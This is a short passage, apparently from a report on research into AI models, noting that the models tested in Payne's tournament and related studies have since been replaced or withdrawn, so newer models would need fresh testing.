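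Newer models have replaced all three in Payne's tournament. Before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs, Google and xAI withdrew two of the models in the study. The most recent study, published by League and Dawson in September 2026, doesn't name its models. The other studies tested no models newer than early 2026, so a government that wanted to predict or coerce a system built on a late-2026 model would have to test that model itself.
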